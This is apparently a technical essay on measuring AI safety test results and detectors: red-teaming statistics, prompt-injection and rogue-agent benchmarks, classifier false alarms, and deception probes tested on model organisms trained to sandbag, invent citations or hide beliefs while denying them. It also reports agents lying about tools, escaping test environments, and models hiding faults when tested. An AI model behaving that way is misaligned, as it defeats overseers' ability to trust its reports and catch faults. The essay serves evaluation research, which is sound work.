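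Testers don't always make clear what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users would care more about the share of replies that were harmful, but nobody can calculate it from the card, because Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

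### From selected prompts to real use

When testers pick prompts by hand, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts chosen in the same way. If a model complies with every harmful request in one particular language, and the test has no prompts in that language, the model could pass a million prompts and still fail whenever a user makes such a request. Its failure rate in use would depend on how often users make these requests, which the test can't measure.

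A limit for real use therefore needs an assumption that links the two sets of inputs. Testers can assume that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate on the test, so a limit of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. Testers who pick hard prompts are more likely to assume instead that a model fails on them at least as often as on real ones. This assumption is plausible for requests that resemble the test prompts, but it gives no protection against failures on kinds of request that the test leaves out.

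### Would the test have found the fault?

A clean result also means little if the test would have missed the fault. Testers can check this with a positive control, a model they know has the fault. They might use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour. If the test finds nothing wrong with that model either, its clean result for another model doesn't provide reassurance.

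Kaur calculates how much a clean result lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. If a testing procedure finds harm in an unsafe model with probability q₁ and in an acceptable one with probability q₀, a clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one clean run divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts for the same effect if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the procedure also finds "harm" in 85% of acceptable models, a clean run divides the odds by only 1.5. Attack success rates alone are therefore not enough to determine how much a clean result lowers the odds.

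According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests find the fault. They would also need enough control runs to estimate that rate, q₁, precisely. If a procedure finds the fault in 9 of 10 control runs, the exact interval for q₁ is 56% to 99.7%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10%, a clean run would only halve the odds of a fault. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the model under test recognizes the test and hides its fault but the control doesn't, the measured q₁ will be too high for the model under test.

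Each of these runs is a whole campaign. A red-teamer who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Treating the prompts as 100 independent trials would wrongly put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%. With one trial, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of 95%, so after one campaign with no failures, nearly every other campaign could still succeed. Five campaigns with no failures lower the limit to 45%.

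The campaigns count as separate trials only if each starts afresh, with different people or random seeds and no shared information. Even then, testers who have learned the same techniques may all miss the same weakness.

### Forecasting from near misses

Another way to study rare failures is to measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, does this with elicitation probabilities. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a random reply to it will show the behaviour in question. A prompt with a 1% probability will usually produce no failure in a single trial, but it is far closer to failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

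The researchers convert each prompt's probability to a score:

score = −log(−log(elicitation probability))

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

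Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3. A straight-line forecast multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here 3/4, for each further tenfold step in rarity, so the next values are −2.25 and −1.69. This means one prompt in 10,000 is forecast to reach 0.56%, and one in 100,000 about 2%.

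Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts. They then calculated the probability that each prompt would make each of four Claude models produce a specific harmful sentence. From the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 of the prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

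The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

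Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when a model answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. For example, 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The forecasts covered up to 500,000 prompts, drawn with repetition from the same 100,000, and were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

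The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in each reply. When no test prompt had at least a 50% chance of producing the keyword but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Developers would want this kind of warning, which an ordinary test result with no failures can't provide.

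The method assumes that the tail stays straight beyond the test data and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of a deployment with billions of queries. They did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

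### Do the forecasts hold up?

The forecasts did worse on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

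They trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. A rare, dangerous kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test makes it too low. The last cause may explain why the method did better on the Anthropic team's prompts, which came from a single set of instructions and were probably less varied than real users' prompts.

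If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 of the population, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 100,000 will contain about ten. A line extrapolated from the test results then describes only the other prompts, and a different formula for the tail wouldn't help. Extrapolation is therefore still limited by the rule of three. A test of 1,000 random prompts can easily miss any kind of prompt rarer than about three in 1,000, and near misses on other kinds may provide no information about it.

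Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether this would work on the most capable models.

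*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives another reason for caution about small tests. Zhou measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was, with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the noise seemed to change the tail index, a standard measure of a tail's shape, by 0.28, which is a large difference. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The smaller samples had passed the usual check of whether the curve fits the data. Those estimates used the top 100 scores in each condition, ten times as many as the forecasting method uses. Zhou compared tail shapes and made no forecasts, so the result doesn't show how large forecasting errors will be.

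### Steering the test towards rare failures

Researchers can also produce rare failures deliberately and then correct their estimates to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an altered, unsafe version of a model to help estimate how often the original gives harmful replies. It finds that harmful replies too rare to appear in ordinary tests of a "safe" model would still occur at deployment scale. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harmful replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events and suggests using these estimates as inputs to the forecasts from near misses.

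In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. The probability of the target behaviour is the product of the shares kept at each step. If each step kept a tenth of the prompts and the behaviour appeared after four steps, its probability would be about one in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies.

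The variations have to follow the original distribution of prompts, so the researchers need a distribution that they can write down mathematically. They use random strings of tokens from another language model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities can be used to compare models on the same strings, but not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

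## How many examples does it take to test a detector?

Testing a detector takes two samples, one of bad cases and one of harmless ones. Enlarging one sample doesn't make the rate measured on the other more precise. The bad cases should represent the lies or attacks that will occur, and the harmless ones should represent the rest of the traffic, which is usually almost all of it.

### How many harmless cases?

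About 140 bad cases are enough to measure a true positive rate of 90% to within five percentage points. A useful false positive rate is much closer to zero, so the margin has to be much smaller:

harmless cases = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / d²

Here f is the false positive rate and d is the margin of error. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 harmless cases, and measuring a 0.1% rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000.

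Many testers choose a false positive rate first and then look for the threshold that gives it. With 100 harmless cases, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on a single example. Suppose the tester puts the threshold at the second-highest harmless score, so that only the highest one raises an alarm. The true false positive rate will be between 0.24% and 5.4% in 95% of such tests, and above 1% in about three-quarters of all such tests. The rate on those 100 cases will be exactly 1% whatever the true rate is, so the tester needs new harmless cases to check the true rate.

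Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest sample that can guarantee a false positive rate below a limit α with 95% confidence:

harmless cases ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This is the rule of three again. The tester puts the threshold at the highest harmless score, so the sample contains no false alarms.

| False positive rate | Harmless cases to guarantee it | Harmless cases to measure it to within half its value |
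|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 290 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 154,000 |

A threshold above every harmless score may be so high that the detector catches almost nothing. With more harmless cases, the tester can lower the threshold. With 1,000 cases, for example, it can allow four false alarms in the sample and still support the claim that the true false alarm rate is below 1%.

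### False alarms per step or per task

If a detector scores every step of an agent's task and any alarm stops the task, harmless tasks have more than one chance to set it off. With k independent steps and a false positive rate of f per step, the rate per task is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each harmless step, and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is usually lower because steps in the same task resemble each other. For the same reason, ten steps from one task don't count as ten independent harmless cases.

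Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Each test case covered ten attempts by the agent, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the detector. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instructions at least once. With so few of these cases, its true detection rate could still be about 8%. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%.

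On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of even 10% or less takes at least 29 cases, so the procedure set no threshold. The detector therefore raised no false alarms, and Gao rightly did not count this as a success.

### When bad cases are rare

The ratio of genuine to false alarms depends on prevalence, p, as well as on the detector's two rates:

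genuine alarms / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × true positive rate / false positive rate

On a balanced test set, with as many bad cases as harmless ones, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 90 genuine alarms for each false one, so 98.9% of its alarms are genuine. If only one conversation in 10,000 is bad, the same detector will raise 90 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million conversations, and only about 0.9% of its alarms will be genuine. The balanced test can measure both rates correctly, but the share of alarms that are genuine depends on the mix of cases the tester chose.

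For half the alarms to be genuine at this prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be 0.009%. Measuring that rate to within half its value takes about 170,000 harmless cases. A small test gives little information about the share of genuine alarms. For example, one false alarm in 100 harmless cases gives an exact interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for the false positive rate, so between 0.2% and 26% of alarms could be genuine.

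*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go rogue, shows how much the assumed prevalence matters. A judge model caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of the judge's alarms would be genuine "even at realistic base rates", but this assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, as in its own test set. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, 1.7% of the alarms would be genuine.

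Testers can work out results for a low prevalence without discarding bad cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does this by giving extra weight to the harmless cases. An earlier version discarded attacks until they made up 2% of the test, which made one detector's interval 2.46 times as wide. Discarding five-sixths of a random sample would lose as much precision. This detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alarms were genuine at a prevalence of 2%, and only 0.4% at a prevalence of 0.1%. The study also found that the mix of harmless cases affected the share of genuine alarms as much as prevalence did.

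### How precise is an AUROC?

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982:

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)}

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of bad cases and n₀ is the number of harmless ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random bad cases both score above one random harmless case, and Q₀ is the chance that one random bad case scores above two random harmless ones. Hanley and McNeil approximated these as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₀ = 2A² / (1 + A).

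For an AUROC of 0.90 with 50 bad cases and 50 harmless ones, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₀ is 0.853, which gives a standard error of 0.032 and a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 0.96. Raising the number of harmless cases to 5,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.029, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 bad cases. With 200 of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.016.

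The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero when every bad case outscores every harmless one, even though a single case can lower a perfect AUROC. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared the safety scores of models with those of versions altered to stop refusing harmful requests. In one setup, the AUROC was 0.98 instead of 1 only because one safe model had a low score.

### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

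As with accuracy scores, testers can compare two AUROCs more precisely by running both detectors on the same cases. Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published the standard method for this comparison in 1988. It assigns each bad case the share of harmless cases that it outscores, and each harmless case the share of bad cases that outscore it. In the earlier example with two lies and three honest transcripts, one lie outscores all three honest transcripts and the other outscores two, so their values are 1 and 2/3. The average of these values is the AUROC, 0.83.

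The analyst calculates these values for both detectors and takes the difference, D, for each case. Then:

variance of the gap = variance of D over bad cases / n₁ + variance of D over harmless cases / n₀

Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85, each measured on 50 positive and 50 negative cases. If they were tested on different cases, the standard error of the gap would be 0.051. If they were tested on the same cases and the errors in the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.6, it would be 0.032. The gap wouldn't be significant in either test. With 200 shared cases of each kind and the same correlation, the standard error would fall to 0.016 and the gap would be significant.

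A paired bootstrap does the same job by redrawing cases and keeping both detectors' scores for each. *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different*, a forum post, used it on 912 responses to compare two ways of building a deception probe. Rewriting the responses in a fixed template raised the AUROC by 0.207 when the probe averaged a response's whole text, and lowered it by 0.192 when the probe used only the last four tokens (the word pieces a model processes). The interval for the difference between these changes was 0.350 to 0.448, so chance in the choice of responses can't explain it.

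That interval does not account for variation from retraining the probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that training a probe from a different random starting point can change its results. To support a claim about a method of building detectors, researchers therefore need several training runs as well as enough test cases.

### Why equal AUROCs can hide a large difference

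Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad cases at the low false positive rates that developers need. Suppose detector C scores 60% of bad cases above every harmless case and gives the rest the same spread of scores as harmless cases. Detector D spreads all the bad cases evenly among the highest-scoring 40% of harmless cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but at a false positive rate of 1%, C catches 60% of bad cases and D catches 2.5%.

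The AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. False positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so differences in the true positive rate there change the AUROC by at most 0.01. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared two kinds of probe on 12 models. The probes' average AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, but at a 1% false positive rate, they caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts.

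A small change in the threshold can also greatly affect how much a detector catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. Those false positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run, so the chance of a false alarm in a harmless run with many turns would be higher than 1% or 2%.

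The true positive rate at one strict threshold is noisy because a few harmless cases determine the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) averages the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This average is steadier, but measuring the low end still takes thousands of harmless cases.

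Sometimes an existing safeguard provides a natural threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts the monitor flags with how many the model refuses. The monitors did no better than the models' own refusals. AUROC alone couldn't have shown this, because it doesn't compare the monitor with an existing safeguard.

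### A threshold set on tokens instead of responses

A mistake in setting the threshold can change a detector's headline result without affecting its AUROC. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at AISI for *Did you lie?* (2026) and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mismatch between the paper and its released code.

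The probe gives every token a score and averages the scores over a response. To flag 1% of harmless responses, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those responses' averages. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the true positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original researchers do not appear to have replied publicly.

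The drop means the correction raised the threshold, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless responses. This is a little surprising, since single tokens usually vary more than averages and should give a higher threshold. Response length might explain it. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and two have five high-scoring tokens each. The ten high scores are 0.05% of all tokens, so they barely affect the 99th percentile. But the two short responses are 2% of all responses, and both would be flagged.

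A correctly set threshold still applies only to the kind of harmless cases used to set it. Cooney and colleagues set theirs on answers to ordinary instructions, then tried the Apollo probe on a model that they had told to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The AUROC was 0.68, so the scores contained some information, but balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. (Training a model to deceive, instead of instructing it to, raises further problems.)

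### False alarms on real traffic

Developers can measure false alarms on their own production traffic. Anthropic has done this for its constitutional classifiers, which block conversations about chemical weapons and similar dangers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers spent thousands of hours on a prototype without finding a method that worked on all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

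A later version, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users. The exact confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The same classifiers did much worse on material close to the forbidden subject. On 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused. The filter for these queries checked only that they were about chemistry, so some may have been dangerous.

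Anthropic can use the rate on real traffic to estimate how many users the classifiers will annoy. Few people ask about chemistry, so this rate barely reflects how the classifiers treat chemistry queries. A chemist would learn more from the results on those queries alone. Sharma and colleagues allowed for such differences when they set the thresholds, accepting an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous.

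In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores real queries without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, including any genuine attacks it caught, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, a fifth of the flagged queries would be genuine attacks. People would have to label a random sample of the flagged queries to find the real share.

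Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the earlier figure counts conversations, which can contain several queries, and comes from classifiers with different rules. Their own comparison of four systems gives a fairer picture:

| System | Production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% |
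| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% |

The final system therefore refuses about a third less than the previous generation and slightly more than the two in between, though it takes far less compute to run. Reliably telling a refusal rate of 0.050% from one of 0.036% would take about 344,000 queries per system, which a large developer can easily collect. The researchers had set the first two systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so the public data overstated their refusal rates on production traffic by about 1.4 and 2.6 times.

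The final system also reduces the problem of rare attacks by working in two stages. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. If that includes nearly all the attacks, they are about 18 times as common in the traffic the larger classifier receives, at one in 550 instead of one in 10,000.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind split the harmless cases for their cyberattack detectors into four test sets: ordinary short prompts, short prompts that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks, and random long inputs. Some designs that worked on short prompts raised too many false alarms on long ones. A single false positive rate for all four sets could hide this, because it depends on how many long inputs the tester includes.

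Real traffic contains many harmless cases but few confirmed attacks, so the evidence on attacks can be much weaker. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The previous generation's rate was 3.7 times as high, but a gap at least this large in the newer system's favor would appear about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent.

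## Where can test cases of deception or misuse come from when none have been sampled?

A developer testing a lie detector can draw harmless conversations from its logs, but it has no such source for strategic lies, the kind it most wants to catch. In a strategic lie, a capable model deliberately misleads its developers or users to achieve a goal. Nobody has a list of such lies to sample from, so testers make their own, usually by instructing or training a model to lie.

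Real cases of misuse are easier to find than real cases of deception, because people attack deployed models all the time. A developer may have confirmed too few attacks, but there are more to sample. There may be almost no real cases of strategic deception yet. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite several incidents since then in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked organizations and tried to mislead people. These cases are realistic, but there are only a few, and they include only incidents that someone noticed.

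### Did the model believe what it said?

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, so a tester can't label it without knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this is the main obstacle to detecting deception, and that the labels in existing test sets are often uncertain.

Many test sets put the model in a fictional scenario, because models rarely lie otherwise. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the US president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered like a novelist, describing the agent's posture and steady gaze before he assured the president that all was well. MASK would label this as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the model may simply have been writing the fiction it thought the user wanted. When Smith and colleagues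 showed MASK's prompts to Google's models, most of the models found them much less plausible than prompts from real companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. (Being asked may have made the models more suspicious than they would otherwise have been.)

A wrong answer can also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of one test, the prompt included a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Since it disclosed this, it probably wasn't trying to fool the user. It may have been trying to refuse while still obeying the instruction to give a letter.

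Prompts can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's model Qwen, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. When Gemini was playing one of MASK's characters, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, it was honest when it said so, but a tester who compared that answer with its usual one would label it a lie.

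Finally, some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching how it behaves when the owner is obviously sceptical would help to tell these apart. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting on reflex too, so its answers might not be something a detector of strategic lies should flag.

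Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these difficulties, and consider them useful but insufficient:

- **Look for known falsehoods instead of intent to deceive.** These are easier to produce, but the tester still has to know what the model believes.
- **Take the labels from the chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model that writes down its plan to deceive is easy to label, but one that deceives without writing it down will be labelled honest.
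- **Train a known belief into a model.** The training sometimes fails to instil the belief, and checking whether it worked is as hard as finding out what any other model believes.
- **Study models acting in realistic settings.** Actions can reveal beliefs better than words do, but realistic settings also leave more possible explanations to rule out.
- **Hope that a detector developed on simple lies will catch strategic ones.** It might, but testing this takes examples of strategic lies.

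Labels are most reliable when the conversation itself shows what is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a false statement contextual if it contradicts clear evidence earlier in the conversation, such as a tool's output. Developers can find such lies by sampling real replies. OpenAI's graders found that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about two of every 1,000 real replies. At that rate, roughly 68,000 random replies would contain the 140 cases needed to measure a true positive rate of 90% to within five points. But misreporting a failed search is very different from hiding a goal, and a detector may catch only the first.

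### What the substitutes could represent

| Source of bad cases | What the tester must establish | Population the cases could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told on instruction | What the model says without the instruction | Lies that companies or users tell a model to tell |
| Model organisms | That training instilled the hidden belief | Models that the same training method would produce |
| Red-team attacks | That the attack got a harmful reply | Attacks by people with similar skills, time and access |

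Red-team attacks have the most reliable labels, because a tester can judge whether a reply is harmful without knowing what the model believes. They are also the most similar to real attacks, especially if the developer recruits outsiders and pays them for successful attacks, though real attackers may have more time or different aims.

Lies told on instruction have a real population too, since a company could tell its sales assistant to deny a product's faults. But safety researchers mostly use these lies to stand in for lies that nobody asked for, and there is evidence that the two differ. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on two Llama models. On a paired version of the AUROC, the detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 for deceptive answers that followed an added instruction, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for deceptive answers without one.

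One reason detectors score high on instructed lies is that the instruction can reveal which answers are false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by recognizing the prompt.

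The researchers then put both answers after the same character prompt. The AUROC of the Apollo probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. That of the Did-You-Lie probe, which AISI trained on a model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones. The AUROC of a probe trained on true and false answers to identical prompts barely changed.

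In another test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All the earlier probes did worse than chance, except one that tends to rank answers in reverse order. This suggests that the probes that did worse than chance partly score disobedience as dishonesty.

These results call for caution for two reasons. The researchers inserted the true answers after the character prompts, where the models would not normally have given them. They also counted the claims of a model playing a flat-earther as lies whenever the ordinary assistant would disagree, although Smith and colleagues doubt that role-play is lying.

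### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It varies what the model lies about and why, and includes both prompted lies and model organisms. One organism assumes every user is a particular gender but denies knowing it. Another does worse on a reading test when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

Cooney and colleagues report that two types of detector had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the settings tested. One was the Apollo probe. The other asks the model a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

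Scores like these could be due to bad detectors or wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, where a model is under pressure to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The second model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If it was always right, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 77% on this part of the benchmark. But the second model also makes mistakes, so the true effect of wrong labels is unknown.

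They also doubt that many existing model organisms know what they are hiding. Most are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at describing itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours before any training to misbehave, it falsely claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms of their own from those two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The organisms have seven types of hidden behaviour. Four of the types steer users away from harming animals, overpraise the work of Anthropic researchers, invent citations about AI safety, or promote themselves. Two believe that the user is male or female, and the last deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. All of them deny it when asked. (Each type exists on both base models, except for one that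 wouldn't lie consistently on Qwen 3.5.)

To make a model organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and had the base model answer about 2,000 questions while following it. GPT-5.5 made small corrections, and the researchers then trained the model to give the corrected answers without the prompt. In the tests, they kept only answers whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

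They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used their trained belief in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

For comparison, the researchers built a test of prompted lying with about 5,000 samples, based on trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. It used 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. They ran it on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. That trend did not carry over into good results on the organisms:

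| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted | Median balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

By balanced accuracy, the Did-You-Lie probe came last on prompted lies and first on trained ones, but this reversal, which resembles the constructed example of the two misuse detectors, is doubtful. The paper presents the prompted medians as results for the organisms' base models, yet it gives different figures for those two models. On them, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88, the Apollo probe 0.95 and 0.84, and the unrelated questions 0.76 and 0.80, so the Did-You-Lie probe was never last. It also had the same AUROC as the Apollo probe on the trained organisms, so its lead there comes from a better-placed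 threshold. The large drop for all three detectors is well supported by either set of figures.

The drop has different causes for different detectors. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already near chance when the researchers only told a base model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, so they seem to miss this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted model, so training the model to lie seems to have made its lies harder for it to detect.

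A fourth detector, a judge model that reads the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on the trained organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. A detector tested on incidents it flagged itself has the same advantage.

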